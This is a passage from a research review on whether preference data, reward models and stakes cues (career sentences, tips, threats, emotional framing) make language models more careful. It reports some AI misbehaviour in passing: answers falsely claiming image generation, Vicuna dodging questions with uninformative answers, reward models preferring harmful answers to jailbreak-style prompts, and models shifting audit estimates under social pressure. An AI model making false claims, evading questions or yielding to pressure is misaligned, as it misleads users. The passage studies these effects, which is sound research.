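| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice directly instead of asking for clarification | +7 points |
| Reddit | Answers definitively, without qualification | +8 points |
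| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's circumstances | +1 point |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |

HH-RLHF contains the crowdworker preferences described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). In the Reddit data, preferences are inferred from upvotes, and LMArena records users' votes between two models' answers. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment were asked to start conversations about values.

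Annotators in HH-RLHF tended to reject answers that expressed doubt, as a model does when it says it has not tested its fix on midnight shifts. Training on these preferences could therefore discourage one kind of care. But the same feature also covers answers that dodge the question, which annotators have good reason to dislike. Movva and colleagues warn that a model may not learn the distinction and may simply learn to avoid expressing uncertainty.

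They found a similar problem in Community Alignment, where mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. The examples suggest that annotators rejected these answers because sustainability was irrelevant to the requests, which included outfits for a formal event and help with a first website. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still apply the penalty to prompts where sustainability matters. The same could happen with caveats. If annotators reject them in casual chats, where they are mostly clutter, a reward model trained on those choices might also score them lower for the payroll user.

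Preferences also conflict across datasets. Movva and colleagues had a language model judge the same features in 10,000 random pairs from each dataset. Flippant jokes raised an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on LMArena but hurt in PRISM, where it had the largest effect of any feature in the comparison. So people's preferences do depend on the setting. But these datasets differ in their annotators, prompts and answers all at once, and they don't show that any one annotator's preferences change when the stakes rise.

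The pool of answers also limits what annotators can express. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, but PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, and these answers often differed in tone or in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in content. So the argument requires the answers in a pair to differ in care, and whether they do depends on how the developer sampled them.

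*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) instead summarises preference data as a list of readable principles. Movva and colleagues compared the top ten principles from this method with the top ten features from their own on each of five datasets. Of the 50 features, 43 significantly predicted preferences, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be broader, such as answering the question directly and with specifics. Both methods explain why one answer was preferred to another, so neither shows by itself whether the reason depends on the prompt.

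### Whether the preferred features depend on the prompt

Movva and colleagues tested this indirectly. They trained one predictor on the answers alone and another that could also use interactions between prompt and answer. Adding the interactions raised the average score across datasets from 0.717 to 0.726, an increase of about 4 per cent in predictive power above chance. In HH-RLHF the score rose from 0.647 to 0.674, an increase of about 18 per cent by the same measure.

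A reward model trained on most of these datasets would therefore gain little from learning interactions, which fits the earlier evidence that reward models make limited use of the prompt. One reason, Movva and colleagues suggest, is that an answer often reveals what the prompt asked for. A fix that begins "Since payroll runs tonight" reveals the stakes, so a predictor can use that information without seeing the prompt.

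A small average gain in accuracy is also compatible with a large effect on rare prompts. Suppose 2 per cent of prompts contain a high-stakes cue, and annotators choose the careful answer 70 per cent of the time on those prompts but 30 per cent of the time on the rest. A predictor that ignored the cue would pick the less popular answer on every high-stakes prompt, yet its overall accuracy would be only 0.8 points lower than that of a predictor that used the cue.

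Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, including mathematics and coding, because correctness may be the main influence on those labels and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. This filter would probably have removed the payroll request too. Their results therefore concern advice and conversation, and provide little evidence of how annotators treat checked and unchecked code.

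### Length and unnoticed errors

Movva and colleagues held length constant because annotators in many datasets are known to favour longer answers. Without this control, features that resembled length were among the strongest predictors. Even if annotators at OpenAI penalised rambling as instructed, annotators elsewhere evidently rewarded at least some kinds of length.

Care is hard to measure in existing preference data. An answer that works through three edge cases is usually longer than one that doesn't, so if an analysis ignores length, raters who prefer longer answers may appear to prefer careful ones. Controlling for length can lead to underestimating the preference for care, because it also removes some of the effect of checks that could not have been described in fewer words.

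How much credit invisible checks earn depends on how often annotators notice the errors they prevent. Suppose the quick fix contains an error in 30 per cent of pairs, the careful fix never does, and the two otherwise look the same. If annotators notice the error with probability d and choose at random when they see no difference, they prefer the careful fix with probability

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 × d

When d is 0.4, annotators choose it 56 per cent of the time. Even annotators who caught every error would choose it only 65 per cent of the time, because most pairs contain no error.

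The probability of noticing may depend on the stakes. An annotator might skim the curious user's message but run the code for the payroll user, which would raise d from 0.4 to 0.8 and her preference for the careful fix from 56 to 62 per cent. The reward model would then learn to reward care more at high stakes, even though the annotator values working code equally for both users. The first premise is therefore easier to satisfy than it seemed, because it only requires annotators to work harder on prompts that look important.

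One result from LMArena suggests that plainly false claims can have little effect on an answer's win rate. Claiming that the model could generate images, instead of saying it couldn't, lowered an answer's win rate by only about 3 points, far less than headings and bold text raised it. Many of these claims were presumably false, since most of the models there wrote only text. But users may have forgiven a false claim if the rest of the answer was good, so the result doesn't show that they failed to notice it.

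### How hidden stakes affect the ranking

When the prompt doesn't state the stakes, annotators assume their own, and the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the alternatives. Suppose three in five annotators imagine a curious user and two in five imagine someone who has to run payroll. The values below are invented, and the Borda counts give each answer half a win against itself, as in Siththaranjan and colleagues' work.

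| Answer | Value to curious user | Value to payroll user | Average value | Borda count, two answers | Borda count, three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick fix | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Tested fix | 2 | 10 | 5.2 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Tested fix with padding | 1 | 9 | 4.2 | – | 0.30 |

When the data include only the first two answers, the quick fix ranks higher because 60 per cent of annotators choose it. The tested fix has almost three times the average value, but its Borda count would stay at 0.45 even if it were worth 1,000 to the payroll user instead of 10.

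Adding the padded answer reverses the ranking of the other two. All the annotators prefer the tested fix to the padded answer, but only those who imagine a curious user prefer the quick fix to the padded answer, so the tested fix gains more from the new comparisons. How highly the reward model scores testing therefore depends partly on which other answers the developer sampled.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every answer, the learned ranking agrees with average value under mild conditions. This result does not apply to stakes, because they change the value of testing much more than the value of a quick reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data on every pair. A better way of fitting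 the reward model therefore cannot make up for the missing context.

### Detecting that something is missing

Siththaranjan and colleagues do offer a way to detect hidden context, which they call distributional preference learning. Their reward model predicts a range of possible values for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, it learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer and predicts

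P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b)/√(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that some annotators love and others hate gets a large σ, even with unlimited data.

They then calculate how much of the variation in value the visible text explains:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within answers)

A low r² suggests that hidden context has a large effect. HH-RLHF was a good test because annotators labelled half of its comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The method gave an r² of 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness, but only 0.53 when the halves were combined without marking which comparisons came from which. Another version of the method gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The combined data again had the lowest r², though the numbers are comparable only within one version.

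On a dataset of bare payroll requests, a low r² would show that annotators valued the same answers differently, but not why. They might have imagined different stakes or just disagreed about whether comments in code are useful.

The predicted range can also change which answer scores highest. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25 per cent of the time. One of their models did so 32 per cent of the time when it scored answers by their average value, but 13 per cent when it scored them by a value near the bottom of the predicted range. In the payroll example, scoring by the low end of the range would favour the tested fix, whose worst value is 2 instead of 0. Every user who sent the bare request would then get more testing, but the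 model would be no better at distinguishing between those users.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues object that the method treats each answer separately and so does not track which users hold which values. If two answers in a long conversation each please half of all users, the method does not show whether the same users lose out both times. They accept that this makes no difference when a model gives a single reply, but it could matter when an agent works for one user over many steps.

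One method keeps a pool of candidate reward functions. It goes through the recorded preferences in random order and at each step discards the candidates that get the preference wrong, unless all of them do. Repeating this with new random orders and small changes to the survivors produces a varied set of reward functions, ideally including one for each group of users. The method needs no group labels, but a developer still has to work out which function suits the person asking.

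Differences between annotators are easier to measure when a dataset records who made each judgement. Community Alignment does this, and Movva and colleagues found that its annotators differed most over whether answers should use paragraphs or lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. Researchers can learn an annotator's stable tastes from her other labels, but they would have to ask her what stakes she imagined for a particular request.

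### Supplying the missing context

A developer could ask annotators to record the context they had in mind. Pitis and colleagues support this idea by splitting a reward model's error into two parts. Let Δ be the true lead of one answer over another and Δ̂ the reward model's estimate, with c the user's real context and ĉ the one the reward model assumes. Then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

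The first term on the right is the error that would remain if the reward model were given the real context, and the second is the error from scoring for the wrong context. Suppose the tested fix has a true lead of 2 for the payroll user. The reward model would estimate 1.5 if it were given her context, but without it, the model scores the fix as if for a curious user and estimates −0.5. Of its total error of 2.5, only 0.5 would remain if the prompt had mentioned payroll.

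Pitis and colleagues built two versions of their preference-reversal data to test the first term. One states a criterion, such as a formal tone that emphasises technical detail. The other describes a situation and leaves the reader to infer the criterion. In one pair, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, either for a nutrition class or for a business competition, and which essay is better depends on the purpose. GPT-4 Turbo generated the data, and in a small check people agreed with its labels at least 95 per cent of the time.

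A standard 7-billion-parameter reward model chose correctly 87 per cent of the time when given a stated criterion but only 75 per cent when given a situation. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 90 to 75 per cent. An effort request resembles a criterion because both describe what the answer should be like, whereas a stakes cue is closer to a situation. The gap suggests that reward models would respond less reliably to "my job depends on this" than to "test this thoroughly". Fine-tuning on both versions nearly closed the gap, with accuracy of 98.5 per cent for criteria and 96.2 per cent for situations.

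However, the situations do not isolate stakes, because the context changes what the essay should contain. The nutrition student needs facts about vitamins, and the business student needs sales figures. A dataset about stakes would have to keep the right content the same and vary only how much checking the answer needs. Reversals would then be hard to build, since hardly anyone with a job at risk would prefer less testing, and many curious users would not mind more testing.

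Pitis and colleagues also told the same 7-billion-parameter model that they were collecting bad examples and that poor answers should score higher. It still agreed with people's ordinary preferences on 65 per cent of pairs from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena). A model that followed the instruction would have agreed on far fewer than half. A casual remark about payroll is much easier to overlook than an explicit instruction like this one.

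Adding context to existing preference data helped only slightly. When GPT-4 guessed a context from each Chatbot Arena prompt and its two answers, the standard reward model's accuracy rose from 77.6 to 79.3 per cent. When GPT-4 could also see which answer had won, accuracy reached 85.9 per cent, but those contexts could have hinted at the winner. The stakes an annotator imagined are hard to reconstruct afterwards.

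Lasting facts about a person are easier to infer from their choices than the stakes of a particular request. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label comparisons as five invented users would, then write a profile of each user from some of those labels. Without a profile, their fine-tuned reward model predicted the users' preferences 53 per cent of the time on average. With a profile inferred from 32 choices, it reached 76 per cent, close to the 80 per cent it reached with the true profile. A reward model could learn from past choices that a user is an accountant who likes detail, but not that tonight's payroll run matters more to her than yesterday's question.

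### Counting stakes cues

None of these analyses counts how often people say what depends on an answer, or tests whether saying so changes annotators' choices. Such a count would be straightforward. Two people would read a random sample of prompts from a public dataset and mark any statement of what a good or bad answer would lead to, noting whether the stakes were high or low. They would separately record requests for effort, along with the topic and difficulty of the task. For each prompt that mentioned stakes, they would judge whether the two answers differed in care, without seeing which one the annotator had preferred.

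If 2 per cent of prompts had such a cue, a sample of 5,000 would contain about 100 of them, enough to estimate the rate to within about 0.4 percentage points but too few to learn much about preferences. If the answers differed in care in only a quarter of those 100 cases, there would be 25 useful comparisons. Finding a thousand useful comparisons would take about 200,000 prompts, so a language model would have to do the first search. People would then have to check the prompts it flagged, because real cues are so rare. Even a model that caught 90 per cent of real cues and wrongly flagged just 5 per cent of other prompts would be wrong about nearly three in four of the prompts it flagged.

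Even a small number of comparisons could affect training. LMArena users tended to vote against answers that refused unsafe requests, and a reward model trained on their votes chose the safe answer in only 8.9 per cent of test cases, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest, the figure rose to 46.2 per cent. Those comparisons were a small share of the data, which came from two LMArena releases containing roughly 240,000 comparisons before filtering. Refusals are easy to recognise, though, and a model might need many more examples to learn something subtler, such as how much testing a request deserves.

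Existing labels could not show that the cue itself changed annotators' preferences, because people with more at stake also ask about different things. To test this, researchers would have to randomly add a high-stakes or low-stakes cue to the same prompts and show annotators the same pairs of answers. They would need about 1,500 independent judgements per cue to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 65 per cent in preference for the careful answer. They could also record how long annotators spent on each pair and whether they found errors planted in the quick answers, to tell whether annotators valued care more at high stakes or just looked harder for mistakes.

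## Tips, threats and emotional appeals as tests of stakes

*Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the claim that a language model does better work when a user adds "This is very important to my career". The claim suggests a simple test of sensitivity to stakes, since anyone can add the sentence to a prompt and it leaves the task unchanged. Other researchers have since tried tips, threats, encouragement and expressions of feeling, mostly on finished models, so their results are better evidence about whether effort varies with context than about why.

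### EmotionPrompt and its headline gains

Li and colleagues wrote eleven sentences based on psychological theories of motivation and added them to the prompts for 45 tasks, a technique they called EmotionPrompt. They tested six models, ranging from the small Flan-T5-Large to GPT-4. Twenty-four of the tasks were fairly easy ones from a set called Instruction Induction. The other 21 came from BIG-Bench, a collection of tasks meant to be too hard for most language models. The BIG-Bench scores were scaled so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is the performance of a human expert.

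Only two of the eleven additions mention what depends on the answer. One is the career sentence, and the other combines a version of it with requests for a confidence score, an explanation and a thorough analysis. The rest include general encouragement, questions such as "Are you sure?", and a request for effort that appeals to the model to take pride in the work and "give it your best". An average gain across all eleven would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of stakes.

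Li and colleagues reported relative improvements of 8 per cent on Instruction Induction and 115 per cent on BIG-Bench. Both figures match the gains in their results table when only the best-scoring additions are counted. The 115 per cent averages two gains on BIG-Bench: the best additions raised the score by 17 per cent with human-written prompts (from 10.16 to 11.92) and by 213 per cent with automatically generated ones (from 2.39 to 7.47). The second gain is so large in percentage terms only because the starting score was barely above guessing.

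If an experimenter tests eleven sentences added to a request and picks the best after seeing the results, that sentence will appear to help even if none of them works. Suppose a model finds a payroll bug 70 per cent of the time whichever sentence is added. If the experimenter tests each sentence 100 times, the best one will score about 77 per cent on average, through luck alone.

Averaged over all the additions, the gains with human-written prompts were small. The BIG-Bench score rose from 10.16 to 10.61, and accuracy on the easier tasks from 51.65 to 51.98 per cent. On the easier tasks, three of the six models improved and three got worse, including GPT-4, which fell from 80.75 to 78.96 per cent. When the prompt also contained five worked examples, all six models improved, by about 2 points on average. The career sentence was the most effective addition on the easier tasks but did poorly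 on BIG-Bench.

Three of the six models, Llama 2, ChatGPT and GPT-4, had gone through RLHF. In the best results on the easier tasks, these three gained 3.7 points on average and the others gained 3.5. Vicuna, which had supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF, gained the most, at 9.6 points. The comparison is weak evidence because the models also differ in size and training data, but it gives no sign that RLHF produced the effect.

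### Accuracy on harder questions

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) recalculated the EmotionPrompt gains from the averages and got 4.42 per cent on BIG-Bench and 2.58 per cent overall. They then tried the technique on GPT-3.5 and five newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. They took 150 questions from each of five reasoning benchmarks and checked every question by hand, because published benchmarks contain many faulty items. They added a randomly chosen EmotionPrompt sentence to each question, leaving out "Are you sure?" because models tended to reply to it instead of doing the task.

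Accuracy rose by about 1 per cent, which is consistent with chance (p = 0.74), and no model improved significantly on any benchmark. This is good evidence against EmotionPrompt as a general technique. It is weaker evidence about stakes cues, because the sentences were assigned at random and only about one question in ten contained the career sentence by itself.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, tested the career sentence separately, comparing a plain prompt with eight variants. One variant used the career sentence. Two offered tips, of $1,000 and a trillion dollars, and three threatened to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy. A longer variant cast the model as an expert who needs money for a mother's cancer treatment. The last was an email warning that the model would be shut down unless it answered correctly in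 all 100 trials.

The five models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini, the only reasoning model. They answered 198 science questions from GPQA Diamond, on which people with a PhD in the relevant field score about 65 per cent, and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, each with ten options. Meincke and colleagues asked each model every question 25 times with each prompt, which gave 4,950 answers per prompt and model on GPQA and 2,500 on MMLU-Pro.

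None of the variants reliably improved scores. Each benchmark had 40 comparisons with the plain prompt, of which about two would be significant by chance. Five were significant on GPQA and ten on MMLU-Pro, and some of these differences were losses. All but one were in the two Gemini models. The other was in o4-mini, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had none. The email sharply lowered both Gemini models' scores on MMLU-Pro because the models responded to it instead of answering the question.

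The cancer story raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on MMLU-Pro by nearly 10 percentage points but had no comparable effect on the other models. The prompt also includes a predecessor who "was killed for not validating their work themselves" and an instruction to do the task fully. These details are a strong hint that the model should check its answer, and that hint may explain more of the gain than the mother or the promised billion dollars.

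### Large swings on single questions

Although the averages barely moved, Meincke and colleagues found large changes on individual questions. On GPQA, the largest improvement was 36 percentage points and the largest decline was 28. On MMLU-Pro, the largest improvement was 28 points and the largest decline was 35. One could conclude that threats and tips matter a great deal but that their effects cancel out.

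Chance can produce swings of this size. If a model has a 50 per cent chance of answering a question correctly with either prompt, and each prompt is run 25 times, the threat will score at least 36 points higher in about one comparison in 130. GPQA had 7,920 comparisons (198 questions, eight variants and five models). Most questions are easier or harder than that for a given model, so their scores vary less. But if only a tenth of the comparisons involved chances near 50 per cent, chance alone would produce about six improvements this large.

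Some swings may still be real, since models are often sensitive to small changes in wording. An experimenter could rerun the questions with the largest swings to see whether the swings persist or shrink towards zero, as chance results would. Even a persistent swing would not show that stakes matter. If stakes made a model more careful, it should improve on most questions where care could help, and similar cues should help with the same questions. A threat that helps with one chemistry question and hurts on the next fits better with a change in which facts or associations the model draws on.

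### Emotional framing in 2026

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise, with no tip or threat, before questions from six benchmarks. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 mostly stayed close to its level without the sentence. On medical exam questions, moving from a slight to an extreme emotion made little further difference, and sentences written by people gave the same pattern as those written by GPT-4o.

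Effects varied most on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could improve one model's performance and worsen another's. The emotions are also imperfect signs of stakes. A user who is terrified of making the wrong medical decision clearly has something at stake, but a user who is happy or disgusted may not.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a small network, EmotionRL, to choose an emotion for each question. It learned from whether the model had answered similar questions correctly with each of the six emotions. Across five benchmarks, EmotionRL matched or beat the average result of using one fixed emotion. It could beat that average just by avoiding emotions that lower accuracy, so a comparison with the best single emotion would be a stricter test. If the gains are real, they show that some wordings work better for some questions, but the chosen emotion need not be the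 one that makes a question sound important.

Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) provide weaker evidence in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior*. They used GPT-4o mini to write most of the emotional sentences, answer the questions and judge the answers, and they ran no significance tests. The largest change in factual accuracy was from 0.91 to 0.93, with encouragement written by people. Baseline accuracy, measured with no emotional sentence and reported separately for each set of sentences, varied more than that, from 0.89 to 0.93.

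### What any added sentence can do

A stakes cue makes a prompt longer and gives the model something else to respond to, so comparing it only with a plain prompt mixes these effects with the effect of the stakes. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) separated these effects by using a filler sentence of similar length and form whose content was unrelated to the treatment.

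The experiment covered twelve model settings, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and open-weight models with reasoning on and off. Each model acted as a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated an item in a manufacturer's accounts, such as the allowance for customers who will not pay. It then received a message that somebody thought the estimate was too high or too low and wanted it reconsidered, with no new evidence. In some versions, the partner in charge of the audit added that a promotion round was coming and the model was the front runner, or the client's finance chief hinted at a job. In the partner's filler version, the partner instead added that a team meeting had moved to Thursday and somebody had booked a conference room.

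Wang measured how far the estimate moved in the requested direction, as a percentage of the gap between the client's figure and the audit team's expectation. Adding a career hint reduced this movement by 11.8 points on average compared with a plain challenge, but by only 5.8 points compared with a challenge that included a filler sentence unrelated to careers. So about half of the hint's apparent effect also occurred with the filler.

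Wang's first filler sentence for the partner praised the state of the audit file, and this alone made the models less likely to change their estimates. Compared with that filler, the career hint significantly reduced these changes in only four of the twelve settings. Since both career hints also praised the model, part of the remaining effect may come from the praise. In the payroll request, a sentence about the user's job therefore needs to be compared with one such as "I'm writing this from the kitchen table", which neither flatters the model nor implies that the program is fine.

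The models responded to the content of the career hints in other ways. Compared with the filler, a hint made them 41 percentage points more likely to refer the matter to a manager or partner and 59 points more likely to mention a threat to independence. A cue can therefore change what a model writes and recommends even when a numerical answer such as the final estimate moves only slightly.

Wang's results do not show whether the models did better work, because the cases have no correct estimate. The career hints also concern what the auditor might gain rather than what depends on the estimate being right. Each model listed the procedures it planned and the additional hours it would need. These are closer to a measure of care, but they are not among the outcomes Wang set out to measure.

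Rephrasing a question can change a model's accuracy more than adding an emotional sentence to it. Zhao and colleagues tested four models on primary-school mathematics problems, either adding an emotional sentence before, within or after the question or rephrasing the question itself. A sentence before the question changed accuracy by at most 1.8 percentage points, while rephrasing lowered it by between 1.3 and 7.8 points. Rewriting the payroll request to make it sound urgent could therefore change the result even if the urgency itself had no effect.

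### Length, judged effort and judged performance

Nahum and colleagues provide the broadest test outside multiple-choice questions. Their 1,305 sub-tasks include programming, stories, plans and summaries. None of the five models belongs to the 2026 generation. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 7, and the performance score includes the effort score. Averaged over the models, the results were as follows:

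| Prefix | Performance | Effort | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.41 | 5.56 | 541 |
| Competition | 5.39 | 5.58 | 534 |
| Purpose | 5.34 | 5.54 | 549 |
| Encouragement | 5.34 | 5.58 | 521 |
| Guilt | 5.33 | 5.54 | 524 |
| Promised money | 5.22 | 5.42 | 523 |
| Threatened loss of money | 5.18 | 5.43 | 569 |
| Legacy | 5.15 | 5.20 | 412 |
| Punishment | 4.87 | 4.96 | 411 |
| Futility (demotivating) | 5.16 | 5.38 | 465 |
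| Meaninglessness (demotivating) | 5.00 | 5.08 | 381 |

The two demotivating prefixes lowered performance, effort and length in all five models. The futility prefix comes close to telling the model not to try, so obedience could explain its effect. The meaninglessness prefix, which shortened answers by 30 per cent on average, is closer to a low-stakes cue because it presents the task as unimportant. Its effect is the best evidence in the experiments discussed here that models do less when the stakes seem low. But the prefix is an odd thing for a user to say about her own task, and a model might reasonably treat it as a request for a minimal answer.

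None of the eight motivating prefixes significantly raised performance or judged effort across the models as a whole, and seven significantly lowered performance. Among the 40 pairings of an individual model with a motivating prefix, effort rose significantly in five and performance in one, Gemini 2.0 Flash with the competition prefix. GPT-4o's effort score rose from 5.83 to 5.97 with encouragement, while its performance score fell from 5.77 to 5.69.

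Nahum and colleagues compare the effects of the two money prefixes to loss aversion in people, who tend to care more about losing a sum than gaining it. They report that threatened loss raised motivation, performance and effort more than promised gain in every model except Llama 3.1. Their detailed results only partly support this. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Mistral performed better with the threatened loss than with the promised gain, but best with no prefix. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed slightly worse with the threatened loss than with the promised gain. Averaged over the five models, reported motivation was higher with the threatened loss than with the promised gain (91 against 82 out of 100) and answers were longer (569 tokens against 523), but performance and judged effort hardly differed.

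Longer answers may even have lowered scores. The experiment cut answers off at 1,000 tokens, so a prefix that made them longer would have left more of them unfinished. Gemini 2.0 Flash probably reached the limit often, since it averaged 761 tokens without a prefix and 845 with the threatened loss. The cutoff can't explain the effect of threatened punishment, however, because that prefix made answers about a quarter shorter. Much of the drop in performance with that prefix came from Llama 3.1, whose score fell from 5.28 to 3.75. The other four models' scores fell by about 0.25 points on average, similar to the effect of the futility prefix.

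The models' self-reports were a poor guide to how a prefix affected their performance. Threatened punishment raised their average reported motivation from 75 to 87 on a 100-point scale but lowered performance more than any other prefix. When the models could choose between two tasks, they picked the one with a $1,000 reward 81 per cent of the time, so they evidently took account of the money, but the same reward lowered the quality of their answers.

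There was no filler condition, so some of the small declines may have come from adding any sentence at all. The mildest prefixes (purpose, encouragement and guilt) each lowered performance by 0.07 to 0.08 points, which gives a rough idea of the size of that effect. The meaninglessness prefix lowered it by 0.41 points, so most of that decline would remain even if distraction caused all of the smaller ones.

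Li and colleagues asked 106 participants to rate pairs of GPT-4 answers to 30 open-ended questions, one from a plain prompt and one from the same prompt with an emotional addition. Ratings for performance, truthfulness and responsibility averaged 10.9 per cent higher with the addition. There was only one pair per question, so having more participants made the ratings of those answers more precise but didn't show how other answers from the same prompts would compare. The responsibility scale also gave its top marks for humanitarian concern and a positive effect on society, which an emotional prompt could encourage without making the answers more accurate.

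In one of the two cases where the emotional prompt did worse, GPT-4 wrote "completely" and "will not", while its answer to the plain prompt used "generally" and "may even be". Li and colleagues suggest that stressing the question's importance led the model to sound more certain. This is only one example, but it shows how a stakes cue could reduce care, if the doubts the model left out were justified.

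The career sentence produced its clearest gain on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. With the sentence, ChatGPT's true answers rose from 75 to 83 per cent and its informative answers from 53 to 66 per cent. Vicuna's true answers rose even more, from 77 to 97 per cent, but its informative answers fell from 32 per cent to none. It apparently avoided false statements by giving uninformative answers, which would not help a user who has to run payroll tonight.

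### Why the results depend on the measure

Accuracy on hard multiple-choice questions is the measure least likely to reveal a change in effort. Suppose a model gets 40 per cent of the questions wrong, and one in ten of those errors is a slip that a second look would catch. If a stakes cue raised the share of answers it checks again from 30 to 60 per cent, accuracy would rise by

0.4 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.012

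or just over one percentage point. The model would be checking twice as often, but the benchmark would barely register it. Null results on GPQA therefore rule out a large benefit to users who ask such questions, but not a change in care.

Length has the opposite weakness, because it can change without any benefit. When Vaugrante and colleagues asked models to think step by step, GPT-4o's answers grew from 531 to 931 characters on average, but its accuracy hardly changed. Threats of loss lengthened answers in four of the five models that Nahum and colleagues tested, so a developer who measured effort by length would conclude that the threats worked. However, none of the four scored significantly higher on performance.

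Judged effort and open-ended quality fall somewhere in between. A judge can notice a missing step that a multiple-choice score doesn't capture, but may also reward detail or tone. Emotional language in a prompt seems to affect the tone of the answer quite strongly. Patel and colleagues had GPT-4o mini give feedback on users' arguments, mathematics and poems, then compare that feedback with what it gave for a plain version of the prompt. It judged its feedback more positive than the plain version's 61 to 73 per cent of the time after encouraging sentences written by a model, and 22 to 27 per cent of the time after insecure ones. A judge who liked positive answers could mistake such a change for a change in quality. The higher ratings in the EmotionPrompt study and the lower ones from GPT-4o could both be accurate, since they concern different prompts, questions and scales.

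Tips and threats also indirectly test the argument about preference training. That argument depends on annotators wanting more care for a user with more to lose. An annotator has an obvious reason to sympathise with someone whose job depends on a payroll program, but little reason to prefer a more thorough answer because the user has promised the model a trillion dollars. Even if preference training had made models sensitive to users' stakes, they might still ignore the tip or treat it as a joke. The career sentence is a fairer test, but it doesn't specify what would go wrong if the answer were bad, and on questions with one correct option, an annotator has little extra care to reward.

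As noted earlier, annotators probably assume that someone plans to use the answer to a bare request. A model trained on their choices would do little more when told that a task matters, but could do less when told that it doesn't. Nahum and colleagues found this pattern with motivating and demotivating prefixes, although a model that simply follows instructions would also produce it. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a low-stakes message that no one could read as permission to do less, such as one from a user who says she is only curious about the payroll bug but would still like the right fix.

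## Requests for effort compared with rewards the model prefers

The payroll user could try to get better work by asking for it ("please test this thoroughly"), by casting the model as an expert ("you are a world-class programmer"), or by promising $1,000 to a children's hospital if the program runs correctly. A model that improves after the request may simply be following an instruction, and one that improves after being called an expert may be imitating how such a programmer writes. Only the promise tests whether stakes act as an incentive, because it contains no instruction and sets no standard for the answer.

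In most experiments with tips and threats, researchers assumed the model would care about the consequence. A stricter test is to find out which outcomes a model prefers, then offer those as rewards.

### Matched prompts with different rewards

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman asked seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, to choose between pairs of outcomes. The outcomes were saving a number of people of one religion or nationality, saving animals, or enacting a policy. Zhou and Ackerman used thousands of these choices to fit a score, or utility, for each outcome. The wider the gap between two utilities, the more likely the model is to choose the higher-scoring outcome. The utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fit. In DeepSeek V3.2's ranking of animals, saving 60 humans came top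 and saving one jellyfish came bottom.

The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, incident postmortems (reports on what went wrong) and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. The prompts came in pairs that were identical except that one offered an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other offered one from the bottom third. Three language models compared the two entries in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes, and the majority verdict decided the result.

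Zhou and Ackerman used the same tasks and judging for three other comparisons. In one, they added an exhortation to the end of the prompt. In another, they told the model it was either "world-class" or "skilled" at the task. All the prompts in these two comparisons promised funding for healthcare at a children's hospital. The third compared a harmful cause with a competition that had no sponsor. The table gives the first-named condition's win percentage, excluding ties.

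| Comparison | All tasks | Essays | Grant abstracts | Postmortems | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred | 51.2 | 50.2 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 47.9 |
| Exhortation against none | 76.8 | 84.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 61.8 |
| "World-class" against "skilled" | 61.2 | 74.4 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 54.4 |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5 | 40.8 | 29.9 | 46.9 | 44.4 |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for preferred outcomes runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so it includes chance and rules out an effect as large as that of the role cue. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred outcome. The exhortation had a reliable advantage in 25 and the "world-class" cue in 10.

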